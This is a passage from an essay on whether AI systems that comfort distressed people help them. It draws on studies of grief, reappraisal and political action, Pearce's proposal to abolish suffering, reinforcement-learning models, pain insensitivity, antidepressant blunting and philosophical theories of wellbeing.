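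All this depends on whether some part of the mind treats the chatbot as the dead person. The nearest evidence is about photographs, from White and Fessler's survey of 164 people whose dog or cat had died in roughly the past two years. Those who looked at pictures of the pet more often were more likely to briefly think they had seen or heard it. How often they looked predicted these mistakes better than how attached they had been or how long ago the pet had died. However, people who miss a pet badly may both look at more pictures and make more mistakes. White and Fessler acknowledge that their results are correlations and that losing a pet differs from losing a person. The mistakes are also only one part of grief, and some people find them comforting.

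If photographs do have this effect, a notice saying that the chatbot is not the widower's wife may not protect him, because people who think they hear a dead spouse on the stairs also know that their spouse has died.

A trial could test these predictions by randomly assigning bereaved people who want such a chatbot to receive it either immediately or 18 months later. It should measure yearning and time spent with living people as well as mood, and follow both groups for the full 18 months, since the Scottish study found no difference at 12 months. Until there are results, a developer has good reason to limit the number of conversations, plan an ending with the user, and never send the widower a message in his wife's name unless he asks for it.

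## When calming a person removes a reason to act

The widower cannot bring his wife back, but many people who take their distress to an AI could change what is upsetting them. For example, a care worker is angry and low because her employer keeps changing her shifts at a day's notice, and she has been meaning to complain. If an AI helps her feel better about the shifts, she may sleep well and never write the complaint. How often this happens depends on how strongly bad feelings drive people to act and how much calming them weakens that drive.

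### What comforting replies encourage

Most comforting replies encourage cognitive reappraisal, acceptance, distraction or suppression. *Emotion Regulation in Close Relationships* defines cognitive reappraisal as changing the significance one gives an event so that it has less emotional impact. For example, an AI might point out to the care worker that irregular shifts leave some weekdays free. Acceptance means allowing a feeling without judging it or trying to remove it, so the AI might tell her that her anger makes sense and doesn't need fixing. The AI could also distract her with a quiz or a recipe, or encourage suppression by advising her to keep smiling at her manager.

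Reappraisal is the only one of the four that works by changing how she sees the shifts. The new view may be more accurate, but an AI can just as easily offer one that is merely soothing. Psychologists have studied reappraisal heavily and usually recommend it, but *Flexible Emotion Regulation* notes that its benefits in meta-analyses are small to medium, which is consistent with it helping in some situations and doing harm in others.

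### Whether it matters that a problem can be changed

The best-known evidence that reappraisal can backfire comes from Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013), in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation*. They measured 170 people's depression, the severity of their recent stress, and how much they could control its causes. They also tested how well participants could regulate their sadness through reappraisal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Keeping Emotions in Check May Not Always Benefit Psychological Health*, participants watched film clips and tried to think about what they saw in a more positive light.

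As Troy, Shallcross and Mauss had predicted, people who were better at reappraisal (rethinking a situation to feel better about it) were less depressed than others when they couldn't control the source of their stress, such as a spouse's illness, but more depressed when they could. Someone who is good at feeling better about a bad job may stay in it and continue to be harmed by it.

However, the study didn't observe anyone failing to act. It measured how well people could reappraise a film, which may differ from how often they reappraised their own troubles. It also didn't randomly assign people to controllable problems, and people who still have a controllable problem may differ from those who have already solved theirs.

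Troy, Ford and colleagues (2017), in *Change the Things You Can*, studied the question using income, reasoning that people with less money have less control over their circumstances. Across three studies with 429 people, skill at reappraisal was associated with less depression only among those on lower incomes. In the largest study, of 301 US adults online, each standard deviation of extra skill was associated with 0.24 standard deviations fewer depressive symptoms among people on lower incomes. The figure for people on higher incomes was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. This difference between the income groups depended on adjusting for life stress. Skill at reappraisal seemed less useful to people with more control, but it didn't seem to harm them, although the 2013 result might lead us to expect that it would.

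A third kind of study followed people through ordinary days. In 2016, Haines and colleagues asked 74 healthy people, ten times a day for a week, how much control they had over their situation and whether they were using reappraisal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Individuals’ Well-Being Linked With When and How They Manage Emotions*, people with higher wellbeing reappraised more as situations became less controllable, and people with lower wellbeing did the opposite.

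Willroth and colleagues (2025), in *Preregistered Direct Replication and Extension*, repeated the study behind this finding and found no evidence that people who matched reappraisal to uncontrollable situations were better off, even after accounting for confounding factors. FORRT's replication database entry, *The Wisdom to Know the Difference*, lists no other attempt. The title of a preprint, *Strategy-situation fit as currently operationalized in daily life may not explain variance* in wellbeing, suggests that how researchers measure the match may partly explain this result.

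Whatever these studies show, calming someone can't stop them from changing a situation that nobody can change. But how much calming harms people who could act is an open question. The participants in Haines's study also judged for themselves how much control they had, and people often misjudge it. The care worker may think she can do nothing about her shifts when her contract entitles her to two weeks' notice. An AI should therefore check what she could do before treating her problem as something she has to endure.

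### Clinton voters after the 2016 election

Researchers can test this more directly in politics by asking people what they did or plan to do. Earlier research had found that people who felt worse about an injustice were more likely to act against it, and that these feelings usually predicted action better than the belief that something was unjust. Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, studied 1,552 Hillary Clinton voters who were upset that Donald Trump had won.

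In six samples, people who reappraised more, or more successfully, took less action or planned to take less. The actions included protesting, donating and volunteering, and in most samples posting online and talking to others about politics. On average, each additional standard deviation of reappraisal went with 0.21 standard deviations less action, or 0.16 after adjusting for how liberal people were. Only one sample had a follow-up, in which 145 people reported two months later what they had done. The link was weaker there, at 0.09, and was not statistically significant in the main analysis, though it was significant in another analysis that suited the data better.

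The last two samples, of about 300 people each, took part in randomised experiments. Before watching news clips of Trump's first 100 days, half the participants read advice on seeing events in a less upsetting way, for instance by thinking that in 20 years this would be "a blip". The others read instructions to let themselves feel whatever they felt. The advice reduced negative emotion, which on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 3.71 with the advice and 4.22 without it in the first experiment, and 3.93 and 4.43 in the second. Both differences are about 0.3 standard deviations.

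But the calmer groups scored slightly higher than the other groups on intended action, at 16.5 against 14.9 in the first experiment and 16.9 against 16.6 in the second. Ford and colleagues still see support for their theory, because the advice reduced negative emotion and people with less negative emotion planned less action. They suggest that being told how to feel also made some participants more determined to act, and that this hid the effect.

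Being upset by the news may lead people to act, but there is a simpler explanation for why upset people do more. People who care more about politics probably get more upset by the news and also do more about it. If so, calming them would not remove their reason to act. Because the advice was randomly assigned, we can conclude that it lowered negative emotion, but not that the lower emotion reduced action.

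The two experiments were also too small to show whether reducing negative emotion reduces intended action. If Ford and colleagues are right about how strongly feelings drive action, a drop of 0.3 standard deviations in negative emotion should reduce intended action by only about 0.07. The pooled results show a rise of about 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.08 to 0.24, which just includes the predicted fall. A study would need about 6,400 participants to detect that fall reliably, and these two had 600 in total.

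### Relief and motivation from day to day

In *The Political is Personal* (2023), Ford, Feinberg and colleagues tracked people's daily reactions to politics. In the larger of two diary studies, 811 Americans completed 12,790 daily surveys over three weeks in late 2019, during the investigation that led to Trump's first impeachment. Each day they described a political event they had thought about, how they felt, how they had dealt with the feeling, and how motivated they were to take political action.

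| Strategy | Negative emotion | Psychological wellbeing | Motivation to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reappraisal | −0.13 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Distraction | −0.12 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Suppression | −0.03 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Acceptance | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 | +0.01 (not significant) |

*Change in points, on scales from 0 to 6, for each extra point of success with a strategy that day. The figures for acceptance come from an analysis of all four strategies together.*

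On a day when someone was three points better than usual at reappraisal, their motivation would be about 0.06 points lower. That is a tiny change on a seven-point scale, but it is about an eighth of the average motivation, which was only 0.51. The smaller diary study, with 198 people, found larger falls of 0.07 for each extra point of reappraisal and 0.10 for each extra point of distraction.

These figures come from comparing each person's days with one another, so stable differences between people can't explain them. Something that changed from day to day still could, such as alarming news, which may make reappraisal harder and also give people a better reason to act. People who were generally good at reappraisal were not clearly less motivated in either study.

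The diaries also show that people can be more motivated to act when they are sad. Motivation rose by 0.04 for each extra point of sadness about politics, similar to the 0.03 for anger. Low mood reduces drive in general, but sadness about a particular event may make people want to do something about it. An AI that treats all sadness as a loss of energy could overlook this motivation.

Ford, Feinberg and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,277 people. Participants watched clips from shows including *Tucker Carlson Tonight* and *The Rachel Maddow Show*, according to the University of Toronto's *Researchers find a daily dose of politics leads to stress*. People who used reappraisal or distraction felt less anger, worry, disgust, sadness and outrage than people who responded naturally. Acceptance reduced all of these except worry. The estimates of how each emotion affected motivation have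 the same weakness as the estimates from the Clinton voters, because both rely on a correlation between feeling bad and wanting to act.

Together, the studies make it plausible that calming people makes them slightly less motivated to act, but don't establish it. The possible loss is small enough that an AI could probably make up for it by offering to draft the care worker's complaint.

### Feelings that people want to keep

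Acceptance looks attractive in the diaries because it came with slightly higher wellbeing and no loss of motivation. *The Psychological Health Benefits of Accepting Negative Emotions and Thoughts* (Ford, Lam and colleagues, 2018) also provides evidence in its favour. The researchers surveyed about 1,000 people, had more than 150 give a stressful speech, and followed more than 200 through two weeks of diaries and a later check on their mental health. People who tended to accept their bad feelings had better psychological health and felt less bad when something stressful happened. But the researchers measured this tendency and didn't assign anyone to practise acceptance, so people with milder feelings may just find them easier to accept.

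Pressing people to be happy may even backfire. In 2011, Iris Mauss and colleagues reported that, among women with little stress, those who valued happiness more were less happy. In a second study, women who had just read an article praising happiness enjoyed a happy film less than those who had not, apparently because they were disappointed with how they felt. The two studies had only about 130 participants in total, all women. Later research found that pursuing happiness was associated with lower wellbeing in the United States, unrelated to it in Germany, and associated with higher wellbeing in Russia and East Asia. More recent work suggests that the harm comes from worrying about whether one is happy enough, rather than from wanting to be happy. An AI that asks the care worker to rate her mood every evening might encourage that worry.

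Some people also want feelings that others would try to remove. Maya Tamir and colleagues (2017) asked 2,324 students in eight countries which emotions they felt and which they wanted to feel. Students whose feelings were closer to what they wanted were more satisfied with their lives and less depressed, even when the emotion they wanted more of was unpleasant, such as anger. This too is a correlation, and contented people may want whatever they already feel. The finding is still a good reason to ask the care worker whether she wants to calm down, since she may prefer to stay angry until she has spoken to her manager.

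### When distress prevents action

So far the care worker has been upset enough to complain. Suppose instead that she cries before every shift and can't read her contract without panicking. Calming her might then allow her to write the complaint. There is some evidence that hardship can stop people from acting. PsyPost's *Personal crises reduce voter turnout but can spur other political action* describes research by Ojeda and suggests that people dealing with job loss or medical bills may vote less because they are overwhelmed, even though they still care. As the title says, crises can also push people into other kinds of political action.

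Action can come from feelings other than distress. PsyPost's *Beyond the stereotype how emotions drive the political actions of black women* reports that both negative and positive emotions about race relations were associated with political action. Anger and fear predicted more participation in less demanding activities.

Calming can also change which actions people support. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that negative emotion sometimes leads to unproductive or violent action. In *Emotion Regulation and Attitudes Toward Conflict in Colombia*, researchers trained people in reappraisal and then showed them a presentation on violence by the FARC, a guerrilla army that fought the Colombian government for decades. The training reduced their negative emotions and increased their support for conciliatory statements, with moderate effects overall. An earlier study of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict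 found the same. When ending a conflict requires a negotiated peace, calmer people may be more willing to accept one.

A simple rule covers all these cases. Let r be the distress that calming spares the care worker directly, and B the distress that a better rota would spare her. Let p be the chance that a complaint from her would succeed. Calming changes the chance that she complains from q₀ to q₁. It leaves her better off when

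r > (q₀ − q₁) × p × B

If the rota cannot change, p is zero and any relief is a gain. If distress is preventing her from complaining, calming her both relieves her and makes her more likely to complain, so q₁ is higher than q₀ and the right-hand side is negative. Calming her involves a trade-off only when a complaint could succeed and calming makes her less likely to complain.

Suppose calming a worker spares her 5 hours of distress, a better rota would spare her 200, and a complaint has a 50% chance of working. If calming her lowers the chance that she complains from 45% to 42%, it adds an expected 0.03 × 0.5 × 200 = 3 hours of distress, so she still gains 2 hours overall. If the chance falls to 35%, it adds 10 hours, and she is 5 hours worse off. An AI can also raise the chance that she complains by finding the relevant clause in her contract and drafting the letter once she is calm.

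An AI can't measure these quantities precisely, but it can notice what she does. If she feels better after the first conversation and writes to her manager, comfort was probably the right way to start. If she comes back upset about the same rota every week for two months, the AI should ask whether she still means to complain. She may decide not to, perhaps because she can't risk her job.

### When many people are calmed at once

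The rule counts only the care worker's own distress, but a better rota would help her coworkers too. Ford and colleagues describe a conflict between a person's wish to feel better and their group's need for them to act. AI could make that conflict matter more, because one system can comfort everyone who has the same grievance, each in a separate conversation.

Suppose the company employs 100 care workers and will fix the rota if at least 40 complain. Each worker decides independently, with a 45% chance of complaining if left upset and a 42% chance if calmed. The fall of 0.07 standard deviations predicted for the Clinton voters would produce roughly that difference. As before, calming a worker spares them 5 hours of distress, and a better rota would spare every worker 200 hours.

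| Whom the AI calms | Chance of a better rota | Direct relief | Expected loss from a worse chance of a better rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 87% | None | None |
| One worker | Lower by about 0.13 percentage points | 5 hours for her | About 15 minutes for her, and 26 hours in total for the other 99 |
| All 100 workers | 69% | 5 hours each | About 35 hours each |

A worker deciding only for herself should accept the comfort, because her complaint is unlikely to change the outcome. If all 100 workers do so, each ends up about 30 hours worse off. An AI that considers only the person in each conversation would make this mistake with all of them.

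The example depends heavily on its assumptions. If the company would give in to 20 complaints, or hold out against 60, calming everyone would hardly change the outcome. Real workers also influence one another, so one complaint may lead to several more. The assumed fall of three percentage points comes from an effect that the experiments did not confirm. If many of the workers are too distressed to act, calming them could instead raise each worker's chance of complaining. If that chance rose to 48%, the company would fix the rota 96% of the time.

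A similar conflict arises in a laboratory game in which one player offers to share some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Ford and colleagues cite a study in which people who used reappraisal accepted more unfair offers. They earned more than they would have by refusing, but refusals give other players a reason to offer fair shares. In a related study, people who reappraised while making offers felt less guilt and so made more unfair ones. An AI that calmed both the care workers and their manager could therefore weaken the pressure for fairness from both sides.

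The workers don't have to stay miserable to get a better rota. While comforting each of them, an AI could mention that rota problems are often shared, suggest asking colleagues whether they have the same trouble, or explain how to raise a joint grievance. It should not reveal what another worker has told it in confidence. If the employer supplies the AI, the workers need to know whether the employer has told it to avoid such advice.

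## Whether people could learn from setbacks without suffering

The care workers needed something to make them complain, but perhaps not misery. If a bad month could feel merely less good than a good one, people might learn just as much from it without suffering. An AI that wanted to help people could then relieve their sadness without taking away anything they need.

### Pearce's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

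David Pearce, an independent philosopher, wants to use biotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life. In a 2025 interview with William Joy, he said that a "more civilized signalling system" could replace suffering. According to EA Forum's *David Pearce*, he wants "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", so feelings would still vary with events but never become bad. He isn't proposing constant maximum bliss, which would leave people feeling the same whatever happened.

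The psychiatrist Scott Alexander illustrates this with numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *Profile*. Suppose human feelings now range from −50 (despair) to +50 (ecstasy). Pearce would raise the whole range by 100 points, to run from +50 to +150. A shop owner would still prefer a good month to a bad one by the same margin, but even the worst month would feel as good as ecstasy does now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, considers the proposal in *Serious Stories* (2009). He thinks Pearce is very probably right that it is feasible, but isn't sure that people should want it. He asks whether removing the worst feelings would just make milder ones unbearable, so that a speck of dust in the eye would feel like torture. He guesses that people could avoid this, and says he has never heard of anyone born without pain who found it intolerable to have too little pleasure. He also guesses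 that an urge to avoid harmful things could serve the same purpose as pain and be less unpleasant.

Yudkowsky also describes a more modest alternative, which he calls the "path of courage". People would remove only pain that grinds down and destroys a mind, and make themselves stronger so that the remaining pain frightened them less. The shop owner might still be sad on the day the shop closed, but would not spend a year in despair. Yudkowsky prefers this path because he doesn't know how much of human nature people can delete before the rest collapses into something simpler. But a child who grew up in this milder world might see heartbreak as the next thing to abolish. Yudkowsky also admits that he may just be afraid of the bigger change, and he ends the essay undecided.

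### Why a constant bonus leaves choices unchanged

The best formal argument for Pearce's proposal comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the sum of the rewards it is expected to bring, with later rewards counting for less:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward next month counts for 90% as much as one now, and a reward the month after counts for 81%.

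Now add a constant c to every reward. If the rewards go on indefinitely, the value of every policy rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

With c = 5 and γ = 0.9, this is 5/0.1 = 50. Every policy gains the same 50, so their ranking doesn't change. Suppose the shop owner has two options:

| Option | How each month feels | Value | Value with 5 added to every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shop | −3 every month | −30 | 20 |
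| Close it and take a job | −4 in the first month, then +1 | 5 | 55 |

After the change, no month feels bad under either option, yet closing the shop is still better by 35.

The owner would also learn the same amount from a bad month. An agent in reinforcement learning compares what it expected with the reward it gets plus the discounted value of what comes next. The bonus raises the reward by 5, the discounted future value by 0.9 × 50 = 45, and the expectation by 50. These changes cancel out, so a bad month falls short of expectations by as much as before.

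However, the same result raises doubt about whether the suffering has gone. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes a reply by the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who argues that if a robot's rewards all became positive in this way and its behaviour stayed the same, it would still yell for help when injured, so its pain would not seem to have gone. The researcher Brian Tomasik, whom Gwern also quotes, finds it absurd that the difference between happiness and suffering could depend on minus signs in a program. The argument therefore shows that good choices don't require negative numbers, but whether people can make good choices without feeling bad depends on how brains work.

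### Where the argument fails

The ranking can change when an agent can end its problem. Suppose the shop owner has a dispute with a supplier. Settling it would feel like −4 this month and 0 afterwards, while fighting on would feel like −1 every month indefinitely.

| Option | Value | With 5 added only while the dispute lasts | With 5 added to every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle now | −4 | 1 | 46 |
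| Keep fighting | −10 | 40 | 40 |

The owner should settle, and a bonus that continues after the dispute doesn't change that. But a bonus that stops when the dispute ends makes the dispute worth prolonging. Pearce's proposal avoids this problem because it would improve the whole of a person's life, but a chatbot that is especially warm whenever the owner mentions the dispute has it.

The argument also assumes that feelings have no upper limit. If ecstasy at +50 is the best a human brain can do, then keeping every feeling above zero means squeezing a range of 100 points into 50, which halves the differences between good and bad options. This wouldn't matter to someone who always picked the best option, but people often make mistakes when options feel similar. Researchers commonly model the chance of choosing the better of two options as

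P = 1/(1 + e^(−βd))

where d is the difference in value between them and β is how strongly the person's choices depend on value. If β is 2 and d is 1, the person chooses the better option 88% of the time. If d is halved, the figure falls to 73%. Adding 5 to both options leaves it at 88%.

People also adapt to a raised baseline. The extra 5 points would stop improving the owner's mood once the owner expected them, as with a chatbot's nightly kindness. According to Astral Codex Ten, Pearce proposes finding a treatment that acts before this adaptation does, so that people adapt around a higher set point. No existing treatment does this reliably.

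### What agents gain from dissatisfaction

People's habit of adapting may itself help them learn. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) simulated agents looking for food in a small maze. The designers wanted each agent to collect as much food as possible, but gave it a reward of its own to learn from:

agent's reward = w₁r + w₂(r − expected reward) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the actual reward, 1 for food and 0 for an empty square. The second part is habituation, which makes the same food less rewarding as the agent comes to expect it. The third part compares the reward with an aspiration level, ρ. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts.

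Agents with aspirations found much more food. Over 2,500 steps, agents that used only comparison collected about 2,097 units on average, against 1,322 for agents that used only the actual reward. A row of four squares shows why. With the aspiration level ρ at 0.95, each empty square gives the agent a reward of −0.95, so the agent rates it below squares it has not tried and moves on. An agent without aspirations rates old and new empty squares at zero and wanders between them. An agent with its aspiration set at −0.1 gets a positive reward from every empty square and will probably never find the food.

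Habituation helped when the food moved. Agents that used only the actual reward had come to value the old location so highly that they kept returning to it, and they collected 840 units over 5,000 steps. Agents with both comparison and habituation collected 2,846. For the sake of argument, Dubey and colleagues count the rewards an agent learns from as its happiness. By that measure, the agents that did best in these experiments tended to be moderately unhappy.

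This may be weaker evidence against Pearce than it seems, because an aspiration level is also a constant added to every reward, in this case a negative one. It changes behaviour because the agents start out expecting zero from squares they have not tried. By the algebra above, an agent that enjoyed empty squares would explore just as well if it expected untried squares to be better by the right amount. Dubey and colleagues tested higher starting expectations and concluded that comparison can't be reduced to them, perhaps because the amount has to be right. So the simulations suggest that learners need to expect more than they have, but they don't show whether that has to hurt. If an AI made the shop owner feel better without changing what they expected from other jobs, the owner might stop looking for another job.

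Dissatisfaction was also sometimes useless. When agents chose between ten nearly equally good options, those with aspirations were constantly dissatisfied but earned no more than those without. An owner agonising over ten similar card readers is in a similar position, and an AI could tell them that any of the ten will do. Dubey and colleagues warn that their simulations leave out social comparison and may not generalise to real life.

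### People who feel little or no pain

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who taught children with special needs, may be the closest real example of what Pearce has in mind. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes how doctors noticed her condition when she was 66. She had needed no painkiller stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is usually very painful. She later scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

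She doesn't seem cold or passive either. According to Astral Codex Ten, she was known for her patience with difficult pupils, gets on well with her two children, attends protests and cries at sad films. Her first husband died by suicide, and she returned to work the day after his funeral. She told an interviewer that when you can no longer help one person, you have to help everyone else. If this account is right, a person can care about others and act on their behalf with very little distress.

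But she has often noticed burns only when she smelled her flesh burning, and by the time doctors found the arthritis in her hip, the joint had badly degenerated without hurting. Habib and colleagues also report frequent memory lapses, such as forgetting words in the middle of a sentence. Gwern adds that she broke an arm as a child and wasn't treated until it had set at a strange angle, and that foster children stole her savings. Too little anxiety might have made her easier to steal from, but the theft could also have happened to someone more anxious.

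The cause of her condition is also uncertain. Cameron has two mutations that affect FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that copying the rarer mutation in human cells cut the activity of the FAAH gene by about half. But Astral Codex Ten describes an amateur analysis of UK Biobank, a large health database, that found a few other people with the same pattern of mutations and no unusual resistance to pain. Drugs that block FAAH have not reproduced her condition either. None had reached clinical use by 2023, and a volunteer died in one trial, though Mikaeili and colleagues attribute the death to the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH.

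Cameron is also only one person, and researchers met her because she had survived to 66. Many people born with no sense of pain die in childhood, often because they don't notice an injury such as a burn. Some also lack other warnings. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a family in which every affected member whose sense of smell was tested had none, so they could not have relied on the smell of a burn as Cameron does. Part of the danger may therefore come from lacking information that Pearce would preserve, rather than from lacking suffering.

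People with pain asymbolia are a better test, because they can tell they are in pain but don't mind it. Astral Codex Ten judges this more survivable than feeling no pain, but still dangerous, since a child who knows the stove is burning her hand may see no reason to move it. So information about damage helps, but it also has to motivate people to act.

Gwern summarises the surgeon Paul Brand's account of trying to build an artificial sense of pain for people who had lost feeling through leprosy or diabetes. Computerised gloves and socks measured heat and pressure and warned the wearers of danger. The wearers ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and the harm would come later. Brand's team then added electric shocks, but patients switched them off when they wanted to do something dangerous and switched them on again afterwards.

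The shocks hurt, but they failed too, so these results don't show that a warning has to hurt. The wearer could easily override both versions. Brand's team didn't test a painless warning that was hard to ignore, such as one that took away a strong pleasure until the wearer stopped. Pearce's proposal would need something like that to work.

Gwern argues that pain must be hard to override because people's plans are often wrong. Someone who felt good whenever they followed their plan might run over burning sand to reach an oasis that isn't there, and no feeling would make them turn back before they were crippled. This is a strong objection to feelings that depend on a person's plans. It is weaker against Pearce's gradients, in which burning sand would feel less good than cool sand whatever the person believed about the oasis, though the difference would still have to be large enough to make them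 turn back.

These cases are mostly about bodily pain, and sadness may be easier to replace. Someone who touches a hot stove has to react within a second, but the owner of a failing shop has months to look at the figures and talk to other people. Still, the owner could ignore an AI's monthly forecast as easily as Brand's patients ignored the warnings from their gloves. A better design might let the owner decide in advance, while calm, that two bad quarters in a row will trigger a meeting with an accountant. The owner could still cancel the meeting, but that would take more effort than closing a notification.

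### What antidepressants do to feelings and learning

Antidepressants provide evidence from far more people. Many who take them report emotional blunting, in which both pleasant and unpleasant feelings weaken. Pearce's proposal would instead raise all feelings by the same amount, leaving the differences between them intact.

*Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, a 2026 review, estimates that emotional blunting affects from about 40% to over 60% of patients. Two surveys of antidepressant users found it in 60% of 1,829 respondents and 71% of 953. The survey figures may be too high, because people with side effects have more reason to answer a survey about them. Researchers also disagree about what counts as emotional blunting. *Prevalence of emotional blunting and its association with childhood adverse experiences* cites rates from 25% to 91% in people with mood disorders, even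 among studies that used the same questionnaire.

Depression itself can also numb people. *Emotional Blunting in Hong Kong Patients with Major Depressive Disorder* cites a study in which almost three quarters of patients in the acute phase of depression reported severe blunting, compared with a quarter of those in remission. Such a large difference suggests that the drugs aren't the main cause, unless many patients had stopped taking them. About 56% of the patients blamed their depression for the blunting, and 45% thought their medication was harming their emotions. Over a third had stopped taking it or were considering stopping.

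A trial in people without depression can separate the effects of an antidepressant from those of the illness. Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, gave 32 healthy volunteers escitalopram, a common antidepressant, and 34 a placebo, for 26 days on average. In one task, volunteers had to learn which option was usually better and notice when this changed. Those on escitalopram updated their estimates after rewards and punishments about as fast as the others, but their choices depended less on what they had learned. In the formula above, the drug seems to lower β. In a second task, those on escitalopram were less likely to repeat a choice that had just brought a reward.

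Langley and colleagues suggest that this may be the blunting that patients describe. That is plausible, but the only clear difference between the groups in the volunteers' questionnaires was worse sexual function on the drug. The effect on performance was also too small to produce a significant difference in ordinary measures of the first task, such as the number of errors.

However, in a second report from the same trial (Langley, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*), 64 of the volunteers played a game for money in a brain scanner, and those on escitalopram learned less from punishment. Earlier studies of similar drugs conflict with this. One found that a week of treatment increased learning from punishment and reduced learning from reward, and another found that two weeks improved both.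 Antidepressants may weaken the effect of feedback on what people do, but it is too early to say that they stop people from learning from their mistakes.

For someone with depression, a weaker response to bad news could be an improvement. Langley and colleagues note that people with depression often overreact to negative feedback and respond too little to rewards. If a shop owner takes one complaint as proof that every customer hates the shop, a drug that weakens this reaction may help them judge the complaint more accurately. Escitalopram is also an effective treatment for moderate to severe depression, which can stop a person from working, eating or wanting to live. Some blunting may be well worth accepting for relief from that, but it would not be worth accepting for someone who is briefly sad about a bad month.

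Patients may not have to accept this side effect either. The Hong Kong study cites trials in which emotional blunting cleared up in as many as 70% of patients after eight weeks on another antidepressant, vortioxetine. In some of these trials the patients knew what they were taking, so the true figure may be lower. If a user tells an AI that their antidepressant has left them feeling nothing, the AI should encourage them to ask their doctor about a different dose or drug. It should not suggest that they stop taking it without their doctor's help, because the depression could return.

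## How theories of wellbeing value sadness

To separate the value of sadness in itself from its usefulness, suppose a doctor offers a widower, whose wife died a month ago, a harmless way to end his grief within a week. The treatment would not change his memories or beliefs, so he would still know that she is dead and that he loved her. He would adapt to living alone just as well with the treatment as without it, and nobody would think less of him for taking it. No real treatment is like this, and grief may help people learn that someone is gone. But if the widower still has a reason to refuse, it must concern the grief itself.

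The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains wellbeing as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than a means to something else, as money is. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) divides theories of it into three families. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain count. Desire theorists think a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists think some things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Social scientists often use a fourth standard, life satisfaction, which is a person's own judgement of their life as a whole.

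| Theory | His grief counts against his life | It counts for nothing | It could count in his life's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism about feelings | Whenever it feels bad | When it doesn't feel bad, as with some bittersweet memories | Only through its effects |
| Hedonism about attitudes | When something pains him | When he feels an ache but doesn't mind it | When he is glad that he still grieves |
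| Desire theories | When he wants not to feel it | When he doesn't care either way | When he wants to grieve |
| Life satisfaction | When it lowers his judgement of his life | When his judgement stays the same | When he thinks his life is better for including it |
| Objective lists | When the list counts pain as bad, or grief keeps him from other goods | When the list leaves out feelings and grief displaces nothing on it | When grief is part of a good on the list, such as love or understanding |

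### Why the theories disagree about the widower

A hedonist would tell the widower to accept, because he would be in less pain a week from now and we have ruled out any later pain that might cancel the gain. A hedonist can still regard the wife's death as a terrible harm to the widower, because it took away years of pleasure in her company, but grieving can't bring those years back.

The philosopher Fred Feldman defends a different kind of hedonism. He treats pleasure as an attitude, being pleased about something, and thinks the strength of that attitude is what matters, according to *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On this view, the heaviness in the widower's chest does not in itself harm him, but being pained by his wife's death does. A sedative that removed only the heaviness would hardly help. The treatment would have to make him mind her death less, which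 many people would find disturbing. In *The Nature of Pleasure*, Mason (2007) objects that a pleasure with no feel at all is implausible, and suggests that the attitude itself has a feel. If so, the two kinds of hedonism would seldom have different implications for grief.

On a desire theory, the answer depends on what the widower wants. He most wants his wife to be alive, and no treatment can give him that. Soothing him doesn't fulfill this desire, because a desire is fulfilled only if the world is as the person wants. But he may also have desires about his grief. Like some of the students in Tamir's study, he may want to feel an unpleasant emotion. He may want the grief to stop at three in the morning but want to keep it at noon. Many desire theorists would therefore ask what he would want if he were calm and well informed.

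Desire theorists have more trouble if the treatment changes what he wants. Suppose it worked by making him care less about his wife. He would then have fewer frustrated desires, but calling this a benefit seems odd, since he would have got nothing he had wanted. A desire theorist can avoid this result by counting the desires he had before the treatment, but must then explain why those matter more than the ones he would have afterwards.

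Life satisfaction can stay high while someone is sad. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 421 people in a 13-year study lost a spouse, at an average age of 69. Of these, 66% were resilient in life satisfaction but only 19% in negative affect, and 8% were resilient on all five of the study's measures. If the widower already thinks his life is good, and would think so just as firmly without the grief, the treatment would not benefit him by the standard of life satisfaction.

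Objective list theorists could give either answer. Most would count pain as bad, so the widower's grief is bad for him in one way. But if grieving for his wife is part of loving her, or part of understanding what he has lost, the treatment would also take away something good. These theorists could also hold that he is wrong about his own good, whichever way he chooses, so an AI that relied on such a list could end up overruling him.

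### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. If only feelings count, the widower might do even better to spend his life in the machine with what seemed to be his wife. Nozick expected people to refuse, because they want to do things rather than just experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people did not make. In a later version, he added that we want certain important emotions "to be based upon facts that hold and to be fitting".

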